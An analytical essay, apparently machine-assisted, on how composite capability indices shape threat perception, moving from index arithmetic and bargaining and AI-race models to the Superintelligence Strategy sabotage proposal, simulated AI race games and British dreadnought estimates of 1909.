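# Capability Indices and Threat Perception in Arms Races, from the Missile Gap to AI Benchmarks

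## What a capability index is and how it can change a government's view of a rival

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported in its annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed" by March 2026. Weeks after the report came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the frontier, the most capable models then publicly available.

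Both findings rest on a capability index, a single figure that combines several measurements of what a state, a military force or an AI model can do. Stanford's figure came from people's votes on which model answered better and CAISI's from scores on a suite of tests, so the two could differ. Governments have long judged rivals partly by summary figures. They have counted bombers and missiles, estimated the cost of Soviet forces in dollars and scored countries' overall power, and since about 2023 they have also had AI scores. Such a figure can reassure a government that has overrated its rival or alarm one that had been unconcerned, depending largely on how the figure was built and who reads it.

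### Building a composite

Statisticians call these figures composite indicators. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote a widely used manual on them, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The handbook cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 composites comparing countries.

The builder of an index first chooses its components, the separate measurements that will go into it. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* allows up to two thirds of the total time for defining the concept and picking what to measure. Often the builder can't measure the capability itself and instead uses a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for it, such as spending or published papers.

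Components come in different units, and aircraft do not add to dollars. So the builder puts them on a common scale. The usual method, min-max, gives the lowest country in the group 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest in between:

scaled value = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Each component then gets a weight, which sets how much it counts. The weights sum to 1, and the index is the weighted sum:

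index = (weight 1 × component 1) + (weight 2 × component 2) + …

Take two invented countries, A and B, in a group of ten, and an analyst who wants one number for air power.

| Component | Lowest and highest in the group | A | B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 100 and 1,100 | 900 | 600 | 80 | 50 |
| Military research, $ billion a year | 0 and 50 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
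| Trained pilots | 500 and 2,500 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 60 | 50 |

An analyst worried about a war next year might give aircraft half the weight and the other two components a quarter each. A then scores 65 and B 57.5. A colleague planning for a war in twenty years might give research half the weight instead, which puts B ahead by 65 to 55. With equal weights both countries score 60, and a newspaper could fairly report that the gap had closed, even though neither country had bought or built anything.

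The OECD and the European Commission call all weights "essentially value judgements", even the equal weights that most composites use, and point out that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence for the weighting. Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. In the example, aircraft and pilots both track the size of an air force, so equal weights give size two thirds of the total.

The other steps can also change the ranking. If a third country in the group expands its fleet to 2,100 aircraft, the scale stretches, A's aircraft score falls from 80 to 40 and B's from 50 to 25, and with equal weights B leads A by five points. B also leads, by 58.5 to 57.7, if the analyst multiplies the original scores and takes the cube root (a geometric mean) instead of adding them, because this method penalizes uneven scores. A plain sum lets strength in one component make up fully for weakness in another,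 which is an odd assumption for an air force, since extra aircraft can't make up for a lack of pilots.

Real indices behave the same way. The handbook recalculates the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure with eight components, for 23 countries using five weighting methods. Depending on the method, South Korea ranks anywhere from second to sixth and the United States from first to third. South Korea ranks second under a method that put more than 20 per cent of the weight on each of two components, technology exports and university enrolment. Finland is first or joint first under all five methods. Comparing methods shows which parts of a ranking stay the same when the weighting changes, and a careful builder publishes each country's range of ranks along with its score.

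### The missing common unit

Varying an index's weights and checking how the results change helps only if the index makes sense to begin with. Nicholas Kitchen, an international relations scholar at the University of Surrey, raises a more basic objection in *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen 2026). He argues that different kinds of power share no common unit, so analysts cannot say how many diplomats equal a submarine. They could if states were able to convert one resource into another as easily as they exchange currency, or if a single issue dominated world politics and each resource could be weighted by its contribution to that issue. Kitchen thinks neither condition holds. Most resources convert poorly and have distinct effects that vary with the setting and the opponent. Anyone who adds them into one total has therefore made arbitrary choices about what to count and subjective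 choices about how much weight to give it.

Proxy measures make this worse. Military spending, as Kitchen notes, measures inputs rather than outputs. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise it without adding any capability, and a single year's budget misses the equipment a country already owns. Gross domestic product can also mislead. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians updated the basis of their calculations and the country's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight. Many formulas for national power would have shown Nigeria becoming almost twice as powerful as a result.

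The argument applies more strongly to some indices than others. Kitchen accepts that scholars can use a rough total, such as the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), as a baseline for studying patterns in the behaviour of major powers over long periods, but not as a measure of what a state can make others do. Kitchen also finds that adding components together works best within one field, particularly in economics, finance and technology, where the components can often be given a price. An AI index stays within one field, so only part of the criticism applies to it. The choice of weights is still a problem. CAISI gave equal weight to five areas of testing, so competition mathematics counted as much as cyber skills, whereas a defence ministry would probably give cyber skills more weight.

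Kitchen still considers some assessment of power crucial for short-term policy and long-term planning. A navy that orders ships today for use in fifteen years needs some view of its rival. Kitchen wants analysts to work field by field, ask how each measurement connects to an actual effect, and then run war games and similar exercises to see what an advantage would achieve against a particular opponent.

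This comes close to what defence officials call net assessment, a comparison of how two sides would fare against each other that considers their weaknesses and strategy as well as what each owns. The Department of Defense (2009) defined it in a directive as a comparative analysis of the military, technological, political, economic and other factors that govern "the relative military capability of nations". For countries A and B, analysts would ask whether A's 900 aircraft have the range to reach B, and what B's air defences would do to them. No weighting of the table can answer those questions. Kitchen describes practitioners of net assessment as sceptical of data-driven methods and says they have preferred separate, continuing studies that are not combined into a total. The drawback is that a minister can absorb a single score in seconds and use it in a speech, which is harder to do with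 a set of studies.

Kitchen's last worry is that officials who keep consulting a score may come to treat improving it as the purpose of policy. People who wear a step counter can similarly stop asking what it means to be healthy and just count steps. American commanders in Vietnam measured performance by enemy body counts, with perverse effects on how their forces behaved.

### From a figure to a decision

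An index can affect the danger of conflict only by influencing people's decisions. This takes several steps, any of which can fail: someone produces a figure, it reaches officials or the public, it changes their beliefs about the rival, and those beliefs lead to a decision.

An index can be wrong because its data are bad, because it relies on a poor proxy, or because its builder wanted a particular answer. Getting a particular answer is easy in AI. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that the AI "race" has produced so many statistics, with so little agreement on which ones matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". The tests themselves can also be faulty. In the same chapter that called the gap closed, Stanford HAI cited a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which AI models are scored). In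 the worst case, 42 per cent of the questions were invalid.

When a figure is reported to the public, it tends to lose its qualifications and appear alongside other figures. Fortune (2026), covering the Stanford survey, wrote in a single sentence that China had nearly closed the gap in model performance and that it led the world in patents, publications and the rollout of robots. All of that came from the survey, but a reader who combines those facts into one impression of China's capability has made a second composite, with weights that nobody chose. A secret estimate carries the opposite risk, that only a few officials may see it and outsiders who could have corrected it never do.

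Threat perception is a government's belief about what a rival could do to it and is likely to do. An index measures, at most, what the rival could do. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo describes theorists who argue that states should judge a rival's intentions partly from its military capabilities, because a large change in armaments is costly and therefore informative. This inference is more reasonable for a missile force than for a score on a coding test, which a company may pursue for commercial reasons. Officials who already think the rival is ahead may also dismiss an index that puts it behind.

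A government that comes to believe it is losing ground may spend more, negotiate, or do nothing. The choice is often dangerous because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) takes this idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and adds Charles Glaser's qualification that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both states end up worse off.

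Escalation here means any step that raises the danger, and it comes in three kinds that need not move together.

- **Building faster.** A government orders more weapons, or pushes more money and computing power into AI, than it otherwise would have.
- **Accepting less safety.** It fields systems before it has finished testing them. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure its developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and the same hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.
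- **Using coercion or force.** This includes preventive action, in which a state threatens or attacks now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. An index that charts a shrinking lead bears directly on that calculation.

An official quoting an index is not enough to show that it caused any of these effects, because people often form the belief first and look for a number afterwards, or manage without one. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by a research group critical of large technology companies, opens with a 2017 speech in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. Both of the 2026 assessments still had an American model in front. In the meantime, the timeline documents, executives had used the Chinese threat to argue against privacy rules and antitrust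 action, an argument that did not depend on any particular measurement. Better evidence would be a figure that appeared before the belief changed, records of officials relying on it among themselves, and a decision that departed from their existing plans.

### Whether the AI rivalry is an arms race

American officials readily describe AI development as a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples, including the White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", and defence secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "speed wins" in military AI. Calling it an "arms race" is a stronger claim, and that term has a technical meaning.

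Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tests the claim of an AI arms race against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. In an arms race, two or more roughly comparable states whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in arms races at above 10 per cent and sometimes as high as 25. Scharre allows that the United States and China may meet the other conditions but finds that AI does not meet the spending condition. One estimate for 2020 put American military research on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Private companies spend far more, but mostly not on weapons, and AI is more like electricity than a missile. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez,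 Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", a contest over which organisations can put the technology to use.

An arms race in AI could be well under way before it met Wallace's spending test. The threshold concerns growth in total military outlays, while 0.7 per cent is a share of that total. A budget line that small could double three years running without adding 3 per cent to the total in any one year. Other researchers use "arms race" more loosely. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, hold that "arms race dynamics are already observable", referring to the testing and spread of AI on battlefields rather than to budgets.

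Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object even to the word "race", because a race has a finish line and they see none in AI. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up the follower too. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later.

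These critics still see dangers in the rivalry. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race can create the security dilemma it is meant to describe, because each side reads the other's investment as hostile intent. Scharre expects military competition in AI to put pressure on safety whatever people call it. He advises governments to stop claiming there is an "AI arms race", because a rival that believes them may skip its own testing to keep up.

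## What formal models and simulations say about knowing a rival's position

Scharre warns about a false belief, but theorists disagree about whether an accurate one would be safer. One tradition in the study of war holds that governments fight because they misjudge each other, so measuring strength accurately helps keep the peace. Researchers who model races for dangerous technologies have found that the same knowledge can push both sides to take greater risks.

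### Agreeing on who is stronger

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued for the first view in *The Causes of War* (1973). In an extract on the blog wiser today (2007), he calls war "a dispute about the measurement of power". He thinks leaders' perceptions of how power is distributed are what count, and he doubts that anyone could measure the distribution objectively except at the end of a war, when the fighting had settled the question. According to a review of the book for the Hoover Institution, the weaker side compromises when both sides can see which of them is weaker, but neither does when both expect to win easily, and Blainey found that leaders going to war over three centuries were typically optimistic. Kirkus Reviews noted when the book came out that, by this reasoning, "a clear preponderance of power" should keep the peace better than a balance.

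An index could settle only part of such a dispute, because a count of missiles covers only part of one of the seven factors that Blainey says make up relative strength. The other factors include how outside countries will behave, how united each society is and what its leaders are like.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats the problem as one of bargaining. Two states dispute something worth $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both put the odds at fifty-fifty, each expects to gain $30 from fighting (half of $100, less the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

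Smaller disagreements can also rule out a deal. Suppose state A puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent and state B puts its own at 70. A then wants at least $60 and B at least $50, which is $10 more than there is. Now let both accept an assessment that gives A a 60 per cent chance. A will settle for $40 and B for $20, which leaves $40 to bargain over and no reason to fight. At these costs a deal exists whenever

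100 × (A's estimate of its chances + B's estimate of its own) − 40 ≤ 100

or, put differently, whenever the two estimates add up to no more than 140 per cent. So an assessment can be rough and still prevent a war. It can even be wrong, as long as both sides believe it, although the side it underrates will get a worse deal and has every reason to dispute it.

Fearon accepts this arithmetic but thinks Blainey left the explanation unfinished. Blainey attributed the conflicting estimates to national moods and wishful thinking. Fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they still disagree, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't. They could then share what they know and avoid the war, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to protect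 its war plans, so its rival discounts what it says. If A demanded less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough whatever its real strength or resolve, so A learns nothing from B's words. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself make war more likely.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better information, because its intelligence service knew the Russian weaknesses in the region and its leaders knew what a decade of army reform had achieved. Russia made no real concessions in the 1903 negotiations because it believed Japan wouldn't dare attack.

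An AI index avoids part of this difficulty because anyone can test a model that a company has released, whatever the company says about it. The proposals for a common measure of AI capability depend on both governments believing the same result. But models that a company or a government keeps private are as easy to lie about as the Japanese army was.

Fearon also shows that states can agree completely about strength and still fight. Suppose the odds are again fifty-fifty, but A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would cost B $40 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost B only $10. A can demand $60, which B would accept in either case, or $90, which B would accept only if its costs are high. Demanding $90 is worth $66 to A on average (0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $30), which is more than $60, so A demands $90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. A capability index could not have helped,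 because A was unsure about B's willingness to fight.

### A race in which everyone knows the score

The case that information can do harm comes from models of a different situation, in which the main danger is an accident and both sides suffer from it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so

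score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise a disaster follows. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − enmity if a rival's AI works. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

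Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and set enmity at 0.8. Losing to a rival whose AI works is then worth 0.2.

In the narrow case the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.4. If the leader starts with a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing a level just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the follower and losing only 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), so it cuts its safety level and the leader has to cut in return. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.125, because the follower would have to go below 0.025 to win, and losing is already worth 0.025 to it (0.2 × 0.125). The leader wins the race with an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster.

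In the wide case the follower's capability is 0.9. It now has to give up far more safety to overtake, and the same reasoning leaves the leader at 0.75, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this to a simple rule, with a ceiling of 1:

leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity

With enmity at 0.8, a gap of 0.8 or more lets the leader take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other conditions. In the first, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the second, no team knows even its own. They thought the second condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That description fits much less well today, because a developer can look up its own score on a public index.

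Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might turn out to have.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.8, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the first row, publishing everyone's position raises the risk by eight points. A team that knows only its own capability skips precautions if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both positions are public, two strong teams also skip precautions if they are close. The second row describes less hostile rivals in a race where skipping precautions gains a lot of ground. Almost every team there is weak enough to skip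 them, and publishing positions lowers the risk slightly because a team that sees it is clearly ahead can take more precautions.

These are averages, but a government reading an index learns one particular gap. That lowers the risk if the gap is wide and raises it sharply if the gap is narrow. The averages matter to someone deciding beforehand whether to have an index.

### When the outcome depends partly on luck

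The weakest assumption in this model is that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a laboratory that is behind sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but replace the certain win with odds. If a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × performance 1) ÷ [exp(m × performance 1) + exp(m × performance 2)]

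The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 99 per cent when m is 50. The last case is close to the original model.

Whether openness makes a race safer depends on how decisive small leads are. Armstrong and colleagues found that when small leads settle the race and the rivals are hostile, publishing their positions is more dangerous than keeping them secret. When luck plays a larger part, openness becomes safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when m is about 6. Two rivals who know they are level cut corners only to improve their chances of winning. As luck matters more, cutting corners improves those chances less, so both quickly restore their precautions. Rivals who don't know each other's positions adjust more slowly. When the outcome is pure luck,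 nobody takes any risk.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers must still search a wide space of ideas. The leading AI companies seem to be in both situations, because they scale up known kinds of models and also invent new methods.

Decisiveness rose during the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in America, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States spent 0.4 per cent of its GDP on the project and tested the device while some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of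 a German bomb drove the work, and ignorance of the rival's position did not make anyone careful. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help the project if he had known that Germany would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also sort four historical cases by how wide the gap was and whether the rivals could see it.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
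| **Capabilities public** | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The public cases fit the model best. When the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, everyone could see the achievement. The American government had let its own satellite programme fall behind, but it sped up the work and launched a satellite less than four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see how far they are behind the nuclear powers, and they accept civilian technology instead of racing.

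The secret cases are less convincing. South Africa had assembled six weapons by 1990, which left it far behind both superpowers, and the wide gap in missiles existed only in American estimates. The table has one example in each box, picked by the people who built the model, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

A wide gap between rivals isn't always safe either. In Stafford and colleagues' model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile holds back a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies.

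Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar warning by a different argument. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every kind of mental work, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For some parameter values, a state with a comfortable lead pauses while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Near parity, both race unless they fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational over a wider range, so in this model an index that made success look certain would be harmful even if it showed neither state ahead.

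Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to races in which the loser also runs risky tests, and the risk rises under all three information conditions. Each state's caution slows only itself, but its rival shares the benefit. This version is closer to AI, where companies that come second still release their models.

### Attacking before the gap closes

In the race models, competitors choose only how carefully to work. A state that fears falling behind can also try to stop its rival by force, and then both the size of the gap and how it is changing matter.

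Suppose state A holds $60 of the disputed $100 and would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that cost it $20. War is worth $40 to A, so it keeps the peace. Then A learns that its rival may soon make a breakthrough, after which A's chance of winning would fall to 20 per cent. War would then be worth nothing to A, and it would have to give up whatever the rival demanded. If q is the probability of the breakthrough,

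value of waiting = $60 × (1 − q)

and A does better by attacking now once q is above one third. An intelligence report that raised A's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent would tip it from peace to war, even though today's balance was exactly as before.

The rival could offer to leave A its $60 permanently, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once the rival is strong, it has no reason to keep that promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and thinks this problem, rather than the growth in power itself, makes preventive war possible between rational states. Better measurement doesn't remove the problem, and a very precise forecast of the rival's rise could make it worse.

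Better measurement can help if it comes early enough. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), point out that most large shifts in power result from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals can see the decision perfectly, the threat of attack deters the investment and there is peace. But a state that might finish in secret is tempted to try, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

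Most real governments have only partial knowledge of a rival's position. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model one state working towards a nuclear weapon while another watches its progress imperfectly. The observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer notices, so the observer may be taken by surprise or may attack by mistake. Bas and Coe report that intelligence estimates of a programme's progress explain how most historical confrontations of this kind turned out. They also find that better monitoring may encourage states to start such programmes.

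Later work by Bas and Coe suggests one reason for that last result. They find that states can agree to stop a programme while it is still rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but rarely in between. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse the early offer and continue its programme.

Uncertainty about the future also restrains governments. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. War then happens less often than the standard models predict. A government that extrapolates a trend in an index and treats the result as known is making the same assumption as the standard models.

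### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed using the fear of a sudden shift as a deterrent. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would sit still while a rival built a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the rival's projects and sabotage any that came too close. It could begin with covert attacks that spoil a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. Since every government can expect this response, none should try to build such a system. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It recommends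 that governments explain in advance how they would escalate and put data centres far from cities.

Under this scheme, an estimate of a rival's progress could lead directly to an attack, so its accuracy matters a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and current assessments of it as imprecise and often wrong. A missile launch is also unmistakable, whereas training a decisive AI model might look from outside like training an ordinary one. One government could cross the other's red line without either knowing where that line was.

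Critics also doubt the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear-armed, going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A developer that loses a training run can restart from a saved copy, and sabotage that only delays a project must be repeated, risking retaliation each time.

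The threat could also make the estimates worse, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres and spread its work over many sites. In Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden investment of this kind leads rivals to attack on weak evidence.

An attack is still possible. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and concludes that the danger is significant, mostly because of the commitment problem. But Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think spying would soon erase any lead, which would leave much less to fight over. The proposal needs a threat that governments believe and a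 measurement they can act on, and the measurement seems to me harder to supply.

### What players did in simulated AI races

No government has yet faced this choice, so researchers have studied it through role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaling almost 200 hours. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. An independent interviewer then questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

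Players who lacked information stole it. Cyber-espionage was widespread, and the theft of trained models or the methods behind them was among the most common events in all the games. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players found it hard to trust agreements to slow down, and deception was common even after they had signed one. These results are close to what Fearon's theory predicts.

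The games' endings are relevant to the preventive-war models. Teams often reached the decisive technology at the same time. In many games the players had by then split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. The facilitators became more worried about a direct military conflict after running the games.

Such games can reveal moves that a model's author never thought of, but they can't show how likely those moves are. The designers built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether governments would race. Players who order a strike face no real consequences. The findings are the recollections of people who ran the game, with no count of how often each outcome occurred. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of information, which would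 require running the same scenario many times, giving some groups an accurate index of their rivals' progress and withholding it from others.

### Predictions for the historical cases

Blainey's and Fearon's arguments imply that an index calms a rivalry only if it brings the two governments' estimates closer together. One side's secret estimate can correct its own mistakes but can't produce agreement, and neither can a published figure that the other side dismisses as propaganda. The relevant records would show officials on both sides changing their view of the balance after seeing the same evidence.

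The race models imply that rivals will build faster and test less when a figure shows them almost level, particularly if officials believe that a small lead will decide the outcome. A wide gap should ease the pressure, except between bitter enemies. If a government speeds up after learning that it is far ahead, the cause is something other than the gap.

Whether a government takes preventive action depends more on how its lead is changing than on how large the lead is, so even a wide lead is dangerous if the government expects to lose it soon. An index could therefore reduce one kind of escalation and encourage another. If it shows that a government's lead has shrunk from two years to one, the government may decide that it still has time to test its systems properly, but it may also decide that this is the last good year to act against its rival.

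## Which indicators officials heed: Britain before 1914 and later evidence

The models of arms races and preventive war assume that a government learns where its rival stands and acts on what it learns. Britain before the First World War is a good test of that assumption, because it was losing its lead over several rivals and its officials argued at length about the numbers.

### A separate measure for each department

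Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* examines how British leaders judged their country's position between 1895 and 1905. They failed to understand the first signs that Britain's industrial, financial, naval and military power was eroding. Friedberg argues that this was partly because they relied on "simple but often distorting indicators" of relative strength.

Each kind of power had its own indicator. People arguing about trade quoted total exports and imports, which could keep rising while German and American manufacturers overtook British ones. The Treasury watched government spending and how much tax the public would bear. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, counted battleships. Army planners calculated how many troops they would need to hold India against Russia.

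The departments had practical reasons to keep these measures, since each matched a yearly decision, such as how many ships to request, and Parliament already understood them. No office was responsible for combining the four, so an official who saw trouble in one field could assume that strength elsewhere made up for it.

British beliefs changed slowly and at different speeds. The French and Russian fleets in East Asia had together outnumbered the British fleet there since 1894, according to Providence's *Dominance to Dilemma* (2025), but Britain did not make the alliance with Japan that eased the strain until 1902. In 1903 the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, began a campaign for tariffs, arguing that British industry was in decline, and his party lost the 1906 election heavily.

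A single composite index might not have served Britain any better. Someone would still have had to decide how many battleships were worth a penny on income tax, which is Kitchen's problem of the missing common unit.

### The two-power standard

Parliament made the Admiralty's measure official policy in 1889 as the two-power standard. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by 1909 the standard was that Britain should always have a larger number of modern battleships and battle cruisers (faster ships with similar guns) than the next two strongest navies combined.

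British ships > ships of the second navy + ships of the third navy

This is an index with one component, and it counts every ship equally. Anyone could check it, and when a rival built more ships, Parliament could work out how many to fund.

The standard did not depend on where the ships were stationed. Suppose a navy has 40 battleships and its two nearest rivals have 20 and 15. It meets the standard comfortably, but if it keeps 10 ships in the Mediterranean and the rivals together keep 18 there, it could lose control of the Mediterranean in a war. Britain was in roughly this position in 1894, when the French and Russians outnumbered it both there and in East Asia.

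The standard also counted friendly and hostile navies alike and assumed that the second- and third-largest navies would fight together. It left out crews, gunnery and smaller warships. McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that since April 1908 Britain had laid down 18 cruisers to Germany's 11 and 66 destroyers to Germany's 60 (Hansard, 1911).

In 1905 Britain began building HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that its name came to stand for the whole type. Many people then started to count only dreadnoughts. This count left out Britain's large fleet of older battleships, so Germany appeared to be starting only a little way behind. A letter in The Spectator (1908) called this way of counting "fatal" and pointed out that Britain's naval ministers had said the older ships mattered too.

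### The dreadnought forecasts of 1909

Germany built its fleet to a published timetable. According to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), its planners also had in mind a ratio of two German capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) to every three British ones. A 1908 law raised the building rate from three capital ships a year to four. British officials had calculated that Germany would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912.

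The Admiralty had also been estimating the maximum rate at which Germany could build warships. In 1906 the British naval attaché toured the German shipyards and concluded that they could complete nine battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty watched the Krupp works at Essen, which made the guns and mountings and was visibly expanding. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, thought Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while a recent internal report had put Britain's limit at six.

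These estimates caused little alarm while the Admiralty had no sign that Germany intended to use its full capacity. Then, in October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that Germany had already assigned the contracts for two battleships that it was not due to order until the following April. The new attaché confirmed the story. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, went to the Schichau yard in Danzig, which refused to let him in. He walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

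The Admiralty made its new forecasts by adding to the old one. If Germany was building four ships ahead of schedule, it would have 17 by the spring of 1912, and it could have 21 if it did the same again the next year. Seligmann puts the expected British total at 18.

| Assumption | German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 | Britain's lead with 18 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Germany keeps to its timetable | 13 | 5 |
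| It builds four ships early | 17 | 1 |
| It does so two years running | 21 | −3 |
| What happened | 10 | 8 |

McKenna presented the danger to the House of Commons on 16 March 1909. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, went further, calculating that Germany could have 21 dreadnoughts by July 1912 and might have 25 (The Spectator, 1909). The Spectator found the government's figures "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to go through them.

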